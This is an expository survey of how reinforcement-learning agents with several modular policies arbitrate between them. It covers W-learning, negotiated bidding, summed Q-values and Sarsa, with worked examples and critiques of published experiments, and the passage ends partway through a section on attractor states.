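# Arbitration among competing learned policies inside one agent

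## What does it mean for one agent to contain several policies?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from rewards. These programs, called agents, observe their surroundings, act on them, and adjust their behaviour according to the results. Most agents learn one policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Some agents contain several policies, each with its own goal, that share one body or one stream of output. The body can usually do only one thing at a time, so the agent needs a way to choose which policy's action to carry out. Roboticists, students of animal behaviour and machine-learning researchers have proposed rules for making this choice, and different rules can produce very different behaviour from the same policies.

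### The basic terms

*W-learning* (Humphrys, 1995), a University of Cambridge technical report, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each time step, the agent observes a state, a description of the world at that moment, and takes an action. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, a number that measures how good or bad the immediate result was. A delivery robot's state might include its position, its battery charge and where nearby people are.

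What counts is the total reward over time. Later rewards count for less, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to today's total.

A Q-value is an estimate of that total for one particular action in one particular state, on the assumption that the agent acts well afterwards. Q-learning, a method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, builds these estimates by trial and error. After each step it moves the old estimate a little way towards what has just happened:

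Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, b) ]

Here s is the old state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the new state. The maximum runs over every action b available in s′, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Once the estimates are good, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

A policy's Q-values show which action is best by that policy's own measure and how much worse the alternatives are. When an agent contains several policies, some rules for settling conflicts between them use the size of these differences, while others deliberately ignore it.

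A module is a policy inside a larger agent. It has its own reward or goal, and it proposes or scores actions. The arbiter is the part of the agent that turns the modules' proposals into the single action the agent takes. Humphrys calls his modules "agents", and roboticists have called theirs "layers" or "behaviours". The arbiter is also called an "arbitrator", "selector" or "gate".

### Why anyone would split an agent

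One reason to divide an agent into several policies is to reduce the number of states each policy has to learn about. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) uses a toy world in which a bunny on a 5×5 grid has to find food and avoid a wolf. The bunny's position alone gives 25 states. Adding the wolf's position gives 25² = 625, and adding the food's gives 25³ = 15,625. A designer can instead write one module that tracks only the bunny and the wolf, and another that tracks only the bunny and the food, so that each has 625 states.

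The saving is smaller if the arbiter also has to learn. An arbiter that needs the full state must still learn over all 15,625 states. Simpkins and Isbell concede this, but point out that the arbiter chooses between two modules in each state, while a single learner would choose among four moves, so the arbiter's table of values is half the size.

Separate policies can also be reused. A programmer who has written a FindFood module might want to add an AvoidWolf module that someone else wrote for a different project. This works only if the arbiter can handle modules whose reward values were chosen independently, and many arbiters cannot.

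An agent's goals can conflict however its software is organized. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) gives the example of a robot that inspects railway track. When a train is coming, getting off the track matters far more than checking the last ten ties, and the robot still has to keep its balance while it gets off. The relative importance of the goals changes with the situation, so no single ranking of tasks works in every case.

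Modules are not strictly necessary. Humphrys (1995) notes that any problem can in theory be treated as one mapping from inputs to outputs for a single learner to acquire, but that the learning methods do not scale up indefinitely. Learners have grown enormously since then, but some newer evidence also favours modules. *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) compared a modular agent with a single deep Q-network in a grid world where the agent had to keep several bodily needs in balance. The modular agent learned faster, needed less hand-coded exploration and coped better when the environment changed. The paper attributes this to conflict between modules, which produces exploration because when one module controls the agent's actions, the others receive experience of parts of the world that their own choices would never have led to. *Having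 multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023) argues along the same lines, and suggests that these advantages may explain why people have so long described human beings as made up of "multiple selves". However, outperforming one kind of network in an environment as simple as a grid world does not show that modules are better than a single policy in general.

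### Where the idea came from

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the idea its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, traces the idea to the late 1960s, when Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a robot with a camera and a hand that copied structures made of children's blocks. Getting the robot to see was the hard part. Minsky (1996), in *Chapter 8 "Smart Machines"*, recalls that programs that searched for an object's edges failed when the edges were faint or hidden, and that programs that searched for surfaces worked only some of the time. The group concluded that it would have to combine methods, and found that hardly anyone had thought about how to do so.

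Minsky's "agents" are much simpler than the modules defined above (Singh likens them to subroutines), but they already raise the problem of arbitration. In section *3.1 CONFLICT* of the book, a child's mind contains a Builder, which stacks blocks, and a Wrecker, which knocks towers down. They conflict when a tower is tall enough for Wrecker but too short for Builder. Minsky proposes that the dispute then moves upwards. Both parts work under Play-with-Blocks, and a long conflict between them weakens Play-with-Blocks against rivals such as Play-with-Dolls. If the conflict continues, it weakens Play as a whole, and Eat or Sleep may take control. The *Glossary of Terms* drawn from the book lists this as the "Principle of Non-Compromise". The rule is suggestive but not quantified, and Singh notes that few people have tried to implement much of the theory.

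Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built a robot whose control system consists of layers. The lowest layer is a complete controller by itself, and each added layer combines with those below it to form a more capable one. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders, level 2 explores, and the planned levels go up to level 7, which reasons about how objects behave. By his 1986 paper, Brooks had finished levels 0 and 1 and begun level 2. Each layer is a set of small machines that send messages along wires. A higher layer takes control by suppression, in which its signal replaces the message on a lower layer's wire for a fixed time. The lower layer keeps running and regains control whenever the higher one stops sending signals.

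The wiring is the arbiter in this robot, and the programmer decided in advance which signals can suppress which. Brooks presents the robot as having no central control module, which is true in a sense.

Avoiding objects is the lowest layer, so the layers above can suppress it, which matters for safety. When Brooks added level 1, its Avoid module suppressed the output of Runaway, the level 0 module that steers the robot away from obstacles. The robot still did not run into things, because Avoid used the same obstacle readings to steer around them and a separate level 0 module could still halt the robot. Protection survived the suppression because Brooks had written it into Avoid, not because the order of the layers guaranteed it.

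Students of animal behaviour call this problem "action selection". Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, starts from a zebra that is short of food and water and within sight of a predator. It can graze, walk to the water hole or stand still to escape notice, but these actions make incompatible demands on its muscles. Ethologists call the point at which the options must be reduced to one action the "behavioural final common path". Some neuroscientists think vertebrates have specialised brain structures for making this selection. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia* assigns this role to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. On this account, a good selector favours the best-supported candidate, gives it unrestricted use of the muscles, and keeps the others from interfering.

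Humphrys added learning, which both Brooks's layers and the mechanisms that Tyrrell tested lacked. He took Brooks's independent behaviours, removed the hierarchy, and made each behaviour a Q-learner with its own reward. He replaced the programmer's wiring with a competition among bids, which he called W-learning.

### Choosing, blending, and settling the matter in training

Humphrys's scheme is winner-take-all, so the agent carries out one module's proposed action unchanged. The alternative is to blend the modules' proposals. *Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Wolf and Musolesi, 2023) presents a system with both options. "Hard selection" picks a single module at each step, while "soft selection" takes a weighted average of the probabilities that all the modules assign to each action. In four test environments, soft selection learned from less experience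 than the comparison methods, but hard selection made training noisier.

Blending comes naturally when actions are quantities, such as a speed or a steering angle. In *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026), one controller follows a planned path, another steers towards open gaps to avoid collisions, and a learned arbiter outputs a single number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix. A separate safety monitor can replace the result when the vehicle is too close to something or the sensor data look faulty. *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) does the same with four controllers, called stabilize, avoid, approach and explore. Controller j proposes a movement and a priority pⱼ, and the arbiter gives it the weight

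αⱼ = exp(pⱼ) / Σₖ exp(pₖ)

before adding up the weighted movements. The formula never yields a weight of exactly 0 or exactly 1. So the avoid controller always has some influence on the blend, and never has complete control of it.

Averaging the modules' movements can also produce a worse action than any module proposed. If there is a post straight ahead, and one module steers left around it while another steers right, the average steers into the post. An arbiter can avoid this by combining the modules' scores for each action and then choosing a single action to carry out.

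Arbitration happens while the agent is running. Humphrys (1997), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, defines action selection as "run-time choice between conflicting and heterogenous goals". A designer can instead settle a conflict before then by writing one combined reward, such as the delivery reward plus twice the caution reward, and training a single policy on it. The network learns the trade-off during training, so there are no separate proposals to arbitrate between when the agent acts. A designer who later decides that caution should have counted three times as much will generally have to train again.

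The distinction between settling a trade-off in training and settling it while acting is not perfectly sharp. Simpkins and Isbell train an arbiter on its own reward, which encodes the value of food relative to safety. The agent learns the trade-off in training and applies it, module by module, as it acts.

### Five schemes and one robot

An arbitration scheme is the rule that the arbiter follows. There are five main ones:

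- Bidding: each module attaches a strength to its proposal, and the arbiter carries out the proposal with the strongest bid.
- Adding values: the arbiter sums the modules' Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.
- Learned selectors: the arbiter is itself a learner, and finds out from experience which module to follow in which state.
- Fixed priority: the designer ranks the modules in advance, or gives one component the power to block actions that it judges unsafe (a "shield").
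- Routing in a mixture of experts: inside one large network, a learned router sends each input to a few of many sub-networks, which need not have separate goals at all.

A small example makes it possible to compare them. A delivery robot comes to a crowd on the pavement. It can go Through the crowd, go Around it, or Wait. It has two modules: Deliver, whose reward comes from getting parcels to their destination quickly, and Caution, whose reward comes from keeping clear of people. Their Q-values are:

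| Action | Deliver | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Through | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Around | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Deliver's best action is Through and Caution's is Wait. Around is second best for both, so an arbiter that follows one module's favourite will never choose it, though one that considers the whole table might. With the same six values, the robot can go through the crowd, go around it, or stay where it is, depending on the arbitration scheme. Setting the two columns side by side also assumes that 0.1 means the same in each. Each module learned its values from its own rewards, and nothing so far guarantees that the scales match.

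The choice of arbitration scheme also matters in trained systems. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) combined rules from several policies that had learned the same task, Acrobot, from different random seeds. In Acrobot, a standard test, the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum above a line. It loses a point for each step, and an attempt ends after 500 steps. The candidate rules conflicted on 89% of steps. Following the most confident rule gave an average score of −443, while picking among the candidates at random gave −187. Several other plausible schemes scored −500, which means that the pendulum never rose above the line in any attempt.

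These policies had the same goals and differed only in their training runs. The same confidence scheme scored −142, beating random choice at −234, when used with a set of rules that consistently matched each policy's top-ranked action, so the result does not show that confidence is a bad guide in general. How well a scheme works depends on the policies it arbitrates, and a designer cannot safely pick one without testing it on those policies.

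## Who wins when modules bid for control?

The arbiter in a bidding scheme can be simple, because it only picks the highest bid and needs no knowledge of the task. The hard part is deciding what a bid should measure. Designers of earlier systems usually wrote a formula by hand and adjusted it until the results looked fair. In 1995 Humphrys pointed out that a module trained by Q-learning already has suitable numbers in its Q-values.

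### What should a bid measure?

The simplest bid is the Q-value of the module's highest-valued action. When the delivery robot meets the crowd, Deliver bids 1.0 for Through and Caution bids 0.9 for Wait, so the robot goes through the crowd. This is a very bad result by Caution's values, at only 0.1, but a raw Q-value doesn't measure how much worse off a module is when it loses.

A module can instead bid the amount it expects to lose if the other module wins. If the robot waits, Deliver gets 0.3 rather than 1.0, a loss of 0.7. If the robot goes through, Caution gets 0.1 rather than 0.9, a loss of 0.8. Caution now has the higher bid, so the robot waits. This expected loss is called the W-value, and in W-learning the modules learn it from experience.

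A module's W-value depends on its rivals. If Deliver preferred Around, Caution would lose only 0.3 by giving way, so it would bid 0.3, even though its own Q-values had not changed. Humphrys also considered a bid he called "importance", which ignores the rivals and equals the gap between the Q-values of the module's best and worst actions. Caution would then bid 0.8 in both cases, even when giving way would lose it only 0.3.

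The argument for bidding losses is that a small sacrifice by one module can save another from a large one. In Humphrys's example, module A values two actions at 1.1 and 1.0, and module B values them at 0 and 0.9. If the modules bid raw Q-values, A wins by 1.1 to 0.9, so B loses 0.9 to spare A a loss of 0.1. A designer could fix this state by increasing B's rewards until its bid passed 1.1, but that would raise B's bids everywhere, including in states where the positions are reversed and B should give way. Bidding losses gives the better result in both kinds of state without any adjustment to the rewards.

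### One step of W-learning

At each time step, the agent goes through the following cycle:

1. It observes the state s.
2. Each module i proposes its best action aᵢ, with a bid Wᵢ(s).
3. The arbiter finds the module k with the highest bid and carries out aₖ.
4. The world moves to a new state s′, and each module receives a reward rᵢ from its own reward function.
5. The modules update their Q-values, and every module except k updates its W-value.

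The losers use this formula:

Wᵢ(s) ← (1 − η) Wᵢ(s) + η [ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − ( rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b) ) ]

The first term in the square brackets is the return that module i predicted for its own proposed action. The second is its estimate of the return it actually got, which combines the immediate reward and the value of the state it ended up in. The difference is the module's loss from not having its action chosen. A module can learn its bid without knowing which module won or what action it took, because neither appears in the formula. Modules with different sensors, or even different sets of actions, can therefore compete for control of the same body.

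Suppose both of the delivery robot's modules start with bids of 0 and the tie goes to Deliver. The robot goes through the crowd, and Caution, which predicted 0.9, gets 0.1. The learning rate is 1 for the first update (then 1/2, 1/3 and so on), so Caution's bid rises by the full difference, to 0.8. At the next crowd of the same kind, Caution wins and the robot waits. Deliver's bid then rises to 0.7 and stops there. If the tie had gone to Caution, Deliver would have taken the lead with 0.7 and then lost it to Caution's 0.8.

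The winner's bid must stay fixed. When the agent carries out a module's own proposal, the return matches the module's prediction on average, so the average loss is zero. Updating the winner's bid would pull it towards zero until a loser overtook it. The new winner's bid would then sink too, and control would pass back and forth forever.

Leaving the winner alone has a drawback, which is that nothing corrects a winning bid that is too high. A large random starting value could keep a module in control permanently, so in the 1996 version of the method Humphrys starts all the bids at zero or below. One unlucky sample can do the same damage. If the world is partly random, a module might suffer an unusually large loss, take the lead on the strength of it, and never update its bid again. The thesis version of the method deals with this by choosing winners by lottery at first. Module k wins with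 probability

exp(Wₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(Wᵢ/T)

and the designer gradually lowers the "temperature" T, as Humphrys explains, until the highest bid always wins. By then every module has lost often enough for its bid to reflect an average.

### Why the competition ends

The bids eventually settle, even though each change of winner changes the losses that the other modules suffer. A module can take the lead only by bidding more than the current leader, whose bid does not fall, so each new leader has a higher bid than the one before. The bids approach expected losses, and with n modules each state has only n(n − 1) of these, one for each pairing of a winner with a loser. A rising sequence drawn from a finite list has to stop. No bid, or W-value, can exceed the gap between the largest and smallest possible Q-values.

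Humphrys calls this a sketch proof because real bids are averages of noisy samples and can temporarily overtake one another by chance. The proof assumes a finite set of states and actions, fixed probabilities of moving between states, and no two equal expected losses.

The theorem guarantees a winner in each state, but with three or more modules the winner can depend on which module led first. Suppose that module 1 loses 3 when module 2 is in control, module 2 loses 9 when module 3 is in control, and all other losses are zero. If module 2 leads first, module 1 bids 3 and takes over, then keeps control because no other module loses anything. If module 3 leads first, module 2 bids 9 and takes over, and module 1's bid of 3 is too low to remove it. Two robots with identical modules could therefore settle on different behaviour because of chance differences in their early training.

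### Negotiation, and the action nobody proposed

If all the modules score the same actions, they don't need to learn their losses by trial and error. Caution already has a Q-value for Through, so it can calculate its loss before the robot moves. Negotiated W-learning uses these calculated losses as bids. At each step, the arbiter picks a random module k as leader, with a bid of 0. Every other module i then bids Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, aₖ), its loss if the agent takes the leader's action aₖ instead of its own preferred action aᵢ. If the highest bid beats the leader's, the module that made it becomes the leader and the others bid again. When no bid beats the leader's, the agent takes the leader's action.

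With n modules, this bidding process takes at most n + 1 rounds. In a test with eight modules, Humphrys found an average of 2.3 rounds over about 40,000 steps, and never more than five. The modules store no W-values. But because the first leader is random, an agent may act differently on different visits to a state with more than one possible winner.

For the delivery robot, negotiation leads to Wait, just as W-learning does. Neither method can choose Around, because neither module proposes it. The full table of losses shows what they miss:

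| Action | Deliver's loss | Caution's loss | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Around | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Wait | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

An arbiter that looks for the smallest number in the last column chooses Around. In symbols, it picks the action a that minimises

maxᵢ [ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, a) ]

Humphrys concludes in *Minimize the Worst Unhappiness (revisited)* that this direct calculation is better than negotiation whenever modules share a list of actions. The direct calculation finds the best action overall, while negotiation can stop at a winner that is only better than the previous one. He allows that negotiation may still be preferable when there are very many actions to check or when actions vary continuously. W-learning remains useful when modules cannot score one another's actions, since they can then only lose and observe the result.

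The rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by its worst-off member, but it compares losses rather than the values themselves. If it compared values, a module with low Q-values for every action would always be the worst off, and would decide every choice while gaining almost nothing. The rule avoids this by subtracting each action's value from the value of the module's own best action.

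### A first test with food and a predator

Humphrys first tried W-learning on a simulated creature that carried food to a nest on a 10×10 grid while a predator moved about at random. One module responded to food, one to the nest and one to the predator. Their tables covered 20, 9 and 10 states, compared with 1,800 for the full problem. A genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best of the previous ones, chose the modules' reward sizes. The score was the food delivered minus a penalty for each meeting with the predator, and the experiment used five weightings of the two.

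The bidding creatures beat the best of four hand-written programs under four of the five weightings. With food weighted 100 times as heavily as predators, for example, they scored 364.6 against 351.1. They lost narrowly, 2.84 against 2.93, when meeting the predator was weighted ten times as heavily as a piece of food.

The creatures' caution depended on the reward sizes. When food mattered most, the search gave the predator module a gap of only 0.17 between its good and bad rewards. That module won 16% of the states, and the creature met the predator 0.41 times per run. With the heaviest penalty on predators, the gap grew to 1.80, the module won 63% of the states, and the creature met no predators in its test runs. But it delivered only 2.6 pieces of food per run, down from 3.65.

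The food module could not sense the nest, so once the creature was carrying food, the module did better when the nest module was steering. It learned to bid below zero, which took it out of the competition until the creature had delivered the food. The two modules learned to take turns in this way without being programmed to. Other patterns were harder to foresee. For example, the nest module bid more when the nest lay in a diagonal direction, because directions happened to be coded more precisely along the diagonals.

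### The house robot

In the main test a year later, Humphrys simulated a household robot that had to put out fires, pick up dirt, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way, and return to a plug to recharge and empty its bag. The house was a grid whose walls and entrances changed position on each run. The robot could sense the direction of nearby objects but not their distance, and it had no memory. There were about 1.2 million possible states and nine actions.

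A single scoring rule defined success. The robot earned 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug. It lost 1 point for getting in the way of a family member. It also lost 0.1 points on every step while a fire was burning or an unseen stranger was in the house, and a further 0.5 if the fire was large.

Humphrys compared a single Q-learner, a hand-written program and several ways of combining modules. The hand-written program followed strict priorities, with fire first, then people, then recharging and dirt. One modular system used a learned switch, a separate Q-learner that chose which module to follow.

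| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | 6.285 |
| Hand-coded hierarchy | 8.612 |
| W-learning, small state views | 13.446 |
| Learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, full state | 14.871 |
| Raw Q-value bids | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

In the version with small state views, each module's bid depended only on what that module could sense. The fire module, for example, made the same bid whenever it sensed smoke in direction 5, even if another module was bidding to move the opposite way. This version scored nearly as well as the learned switch with the same number of modules, and it stored only 1,600 numbers instead of about 9.6 million.

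The table looks like a strong result for bidding, and especially for bidding by loss. The comparison is less even than it looks.

The bidding systems benefited from being tuned on the overall score. Multiplying a module's rewards by a constant multiplies its W-values without changing its favourite actions, so reward sizes determine how often each module wins. Humphrys ran a separate genetic search for each bidding scheme, with a population of about 60 over about 30 generations, and judged every candidate by the overall score. The table shows the best of roughly 1,800 candidates per scheme. The search therefore used the overall score to decide how much influence each module had, although, as Humphrys says, the modules settled control among themselves without access to that score.

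A small change in reward size can reverse a decision. If Deliver's rewards were 20% larger, its loss from waiting would be 0.84 instead of 0.7. That exceeds Caution's 0.8, so the delivery robot would go through the crowd.

The learned switch also chose among only five modules, because more would have made its own learning problem larger, while the bidding systems had eight. One of the extra three steered the robot towards open space, and the searches gave it a substantial reward in every bidding system. Humphrys notes that this module and the dirt module together kept the robot wandering, which is a good way to find fires, dirt and strangers. The switch might have scored higher with the same eight modules. The single Q-learner was a weak baseline too. Its networks had ten hidden units each, and it scored lower than a fairly simple hand-written program.

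The 14.871 for W-learning with the full state is not quite a test of W-learning, because the modules learned their bids from a run in which the winners were random. Humphrys did this because storing bids for so many states required neural networks, and a network cannot easily keep the winner's bid fixed while it learns about other states. The resulting bids measured a module's average loss over all its possible rivals rather than its loss under the rival that would actually win, and he concedes that this quantity "doesn't really mean anything".

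The fairest comparison in the table is between raw Q-value bids and Negotiated W-learning. Both used the same eight modules, the same actions and the same kind of search, and neither had to learn its bids. Negotiated W-learning scored 19% higher. But both were tested in only one simulated house, and the results include no measure of how much the scores would vary across repeated searches.

Oddly, raw bids beat both learned versions of W-learning. Humphrys suggests that the house seldom produced the kind of conflict in which it helps to bid losses. Nearly all the modules' goals involved moving towards or away from something. When a detour set one module back only a little, the two modules usually preferred similar directions, so the other module had little to lose either.

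In the best system the searches found with raw bids, the module that avoids the family had a reward of only 0.08, compared with 0.74 in the best system with Negotiated W-learning. The likely reason is that this module earned its reward on every step when it was not in the way. With γ at 0.6, a steady reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5r. At a reward of 0.74, the module would have made a raw bid of about 1.85 almost everywhere, even in an empty room, and few other modules could have matched it. The search had to shrink the module's rewards, which also weakened it when a family member was nearby. A loss bid avoids this problem because the steady reward appears in both the prediction and the outcome, and cancels.

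Raw bidding would work even worse if the same goal were written as a penalty. A module that gets −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise can never have a Q-value above zero, so it would lose to any module that expected a positive return. Many safety goals are most naturally written this way. Under raw bidding, such a module would have the least influence when it was needed, but its loss bid would be large whenever a rival's action was dangerous.

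### A real robot

In *Behavior Coordination for a Mobile Visuo-Motor System in an Augmented Real-World Environment*, Surmeli and Gross (2002) tried W-learning on a Khepera, a miniature wheeled robot, in a maze with coloured patches projected onto it. The Bump module drove fast and straight while avoiding obstacles, Thirst looked for blue patches, and Escape kept away from patches of another colour. For comparison, they trained a single learner on the sum of the three rewards. Trials started from seven different places and ended with a collision or after 51 steps.

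The single learner earned the most reward per step, a total of 6.6 over the seven starting points, compared with 2.3 for Negotiated W-learning, 1.3 for ordinary W-learning and −0.7 for W-learning with the full state. The results varied widely (the standard deviation was 4.3 for the single learner and 3.4 for Negotiated W-learning), so the exact sizes of the gaps mean little. All the bidding systems still did better than any of the three modules alone.

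Surmeli and Gross offer several explanations. The single learner trained directly on the total reward, which W-learning never uses. It could also plan a sequence of moves that served several goals, whereas a winning module plans only for its own goal. In addition, each module had the same weight throughout the maze, although different weights worked better in different places. Surmeli and Gross don't describe a search for good reward sizes like the one behind the house-robot scores, and this may account for much of the difference between the two experiments.

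With only Bump, the obstacle avoider, in control, the robot drove for 292 of a possible 357 steps across the seven starts. Under Negotiated W-learning it drove for 193, because the other modules outbid Bump often enough for the robot to crash sooner.

### Bids from neural networks

W-learning stores its bids in tables, which are impractical when the input is a camera image. Two later lines of work replaced the tables with deep networks.

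Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, trained three networks to control a simulated vacuum cleaner, one each for avoiding collisions, cleaning and recharging. Each network also learned a "decision value", which predicted the size of upcoming rewards and punishments, counting both as positive. The collision network's decision value therefore rose as the cleaner approached a wall. No module wins outright, because the arbiter combines the Q-values of all three. It rescales each module's Q-values to run from 0 to 1, multiplies them by the module's decision value and by a priority that the user sets, and adds the results across modules. A decision value is closer to Humphrys's "importance" than to a W-value, since it ignores what the other modules propose.

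The purpose was to let users change the priorities after training. Tajmajer reports that decision values helped preserve performance in seven of the nine altered settings. But he compared each version with its own score under equal priorities, where the version with decision values did much worse (−75.9 against −38.5). Its total reward was higher in only four of the ten settings. Three of those four put cleaning first, and in those three the benefit was large. With priorities of 0.3 for avoiding collisions, 0.5 for cleaning and 0.2 for recharging, the collision penalty was 90 with decision values and 219 without them. So decision values protected the collision module when a user lowered its priority, but they reduced total reward in most other settings.

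*Deep W-Networks* (Hribar, Hackett and Dusparic, 2023) stayed closer to the original method. Each module has one deep network for its Q-values and another for its W-values, and the module with the highest W-value wins control. Each network learns from a store of past experiences. The W-networks start learning later than the Q-networks, so that the Q-networks' predictions, which they rely on, have time to improve.

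The first tests of this method used standard benchmark problems. Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, then applied it to a web server that can switch between 42 configurations while running. One module tried to reduce response time and the other to reduce cost, using costs that the experimenters had generated at random. They compared it with a single deep Q-network and with a simple rule that nearly always uses the best configuration found so far, both trained on the sum of the two rewards. These are the averages for the last hundred steps, where lower is better:

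| Method | Response time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deep W-Networks | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 |
| Single deep Q-network | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 |
| Simple rule | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 |

Deep W-Networks had the best response time and the worst cost, though Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that the differences are within the range of uncertainty. Adding the two columns puts the simple rule ahead, with 0.371 against 0.404 for Deep W-Networks. The bidding system's results varied widely because it alternated between configurations, while the simple rule picked one and kept it.

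The experiment may also not have tested Humphrys's formula. His formula starts from the Q-value of the action that the losing module proposed, but the one Rosero and colleagues print starts from the Q-value of the action that the agent carried out. Once a module has learned accurate Q-values, that value already equals the average return from the action, so the difference between the Q-value and the return averages zero and the bid doesn't measure the module's loss. This may be only a misprint. If the program used the same formula, the modules' bids were largely noise, which would also help explain why control kept switching between them.

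## What happens when the modules' values are added up?

In a bidding scheme, each module sends the arbiter one proposal and one number, so most of what it has learned about the other actions goes unused. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed a scheme that uses all of it. Each module reports its Q-value for every available action, and the arbiter carries out the action with the largest sum. For the delivery robot at the crowd, the sums are:

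| Action | Deliver | Caution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Around | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The robot goes around the crowd, an action that neither module would have proposed.

Humphrys's rule of minimising the worst loss also picks Around, but the two rules can disagree. In a sum, a gain for one module makes up for an equal loss to another, so several modules with mild preferences can outweigh one with a strong preference. Suppose the robot carries parcels for three customers and has a separate Deliver module for each, all with the values in the table. The sums become 3.1 for Through, 3.0 for Around and 1.8 for Wait, so the robot goes through the crowd. Under loss bidding, each Deliver module would bid 0.7 and Caution would still win with 0.8. Summing the values may give the right answer if three late parcels are three times as bad as one.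 But a designer who adds more task modules can also weaken a safety module's influence without changing the safety module itself.

In the same year, Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard published GM-Sarsa, a method that Simpkins and Isbell describe as equivalent. GM stands for "greatest mass", and researchers have since used the method to schedule eye movements, control robots and plan maintenance in the petroleum industry. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, describe a simulated walker with three modules, one each for staying on the pavement, picking up litter and avoiding obstacles. The walker chooses each action at random, with higher sums more likely, and its choices usually become less random as it learns.

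Each module needs its own reward to learn from, but sometimes the agent receives only a total. In Rothkopf and Ballard's solution, each module is given the sum of the other active modules' estimates of their own rewards, and it can subtract that sum from the total and treat the remainder as its own reward. Varied combinations of tasks help determine each module's share. If modules A and B always run together and earn 3, there is no way to tell how much each one earned. If A and C also earn 4 together, and B and C earn 5, the only consistent answer is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C.

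### Which future should a module assume?

Adding Q-values makes sense if the agent's reward at each step is the sum of the modules' rewards and the modules share a discount factor. For any fixed policy, the agent's total future reward is then the sum of the modules' future rewards, so its Q-value is the sum of their Q-values.

The argument works only if all the modules' values are based on the same future policy, and with Q-learning they aren't. The Q-learning update uses max Q(s′, b), the module's highest value for any action in the next state. Deliver's value for Wait is therefore based on the robot doing whatever suits Deliver from the next step onwards, and Caution's value is based on the robot doing whatever suits Caution, so the arbiter adds the values of two futures that cannot both happen.

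Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, avoids this by using the action that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action the arbiter chooses in state s′, regardless of which module it favours. Sarsa stands for state, action, reward, state, action. Rothkopf and Ballard note that Sarsa suits modules because a module cannot depend on the agent following its recommendations. Russell and Zimdars report that the agent reaches the best overall policy if every module learns with Sarsa, but not if the modules use Q-learning. Simpkins and Isbell add that this requires the modules' reward scales to be comparable.

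### An agent that never moves

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) show in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that the error from Q-learning can stop an agent from pursuing any of its goals. Suppose an agent has two goals, each worth 1, and one module for each. Reaching either goal takes one step and ends the task. The agent can also stay where it is, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Sum |
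|---|---|---|---|
| Go to goal 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to goal 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Module 1's value for staying is 0.9 because it is calculated as if the agent will go to goal 1 on the next step. Module 2's value for staying is calculated as if the agent will go to goal 2. Staying has the highest sum, so the agent stays. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it stays again and never collects any reward. Either module alone would have sent the agent straight to that module's goal.

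Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. They compare the agent to Buridan's ass, the hypothetical donkey that starves because it cannot choose between food and water. Attractors can also occur when the goals differ in value. If goal 2 were worth only 0.5, staying would score 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, which still beats going to goal 1. With goals worth r₁ and r₂, the agent stays whenever γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂. If the goals are equal, it stays at any discount factor above 0.5. Breaking ties at random doesn't help, because staying scores strictly higher than going to either goal.

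Sarsa removes this attractor. While the agent stays, neither module receives any reward, so both values for staying fall towards zero. Once their sum drops below 1, the agent goes to one of the goals. If it settles on goal 1, module 1's value for staying is 0.9 and module 2's is 0, since the agent will never reach goal 2. Their sum is 0.9, which is less than the value of 1 for going to the goal at once.

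The general condition for an attractor compares two quantities that are easy to confuse:

maxₐ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) < γ Σᵢ maxₐ Qᵢ(s, a)

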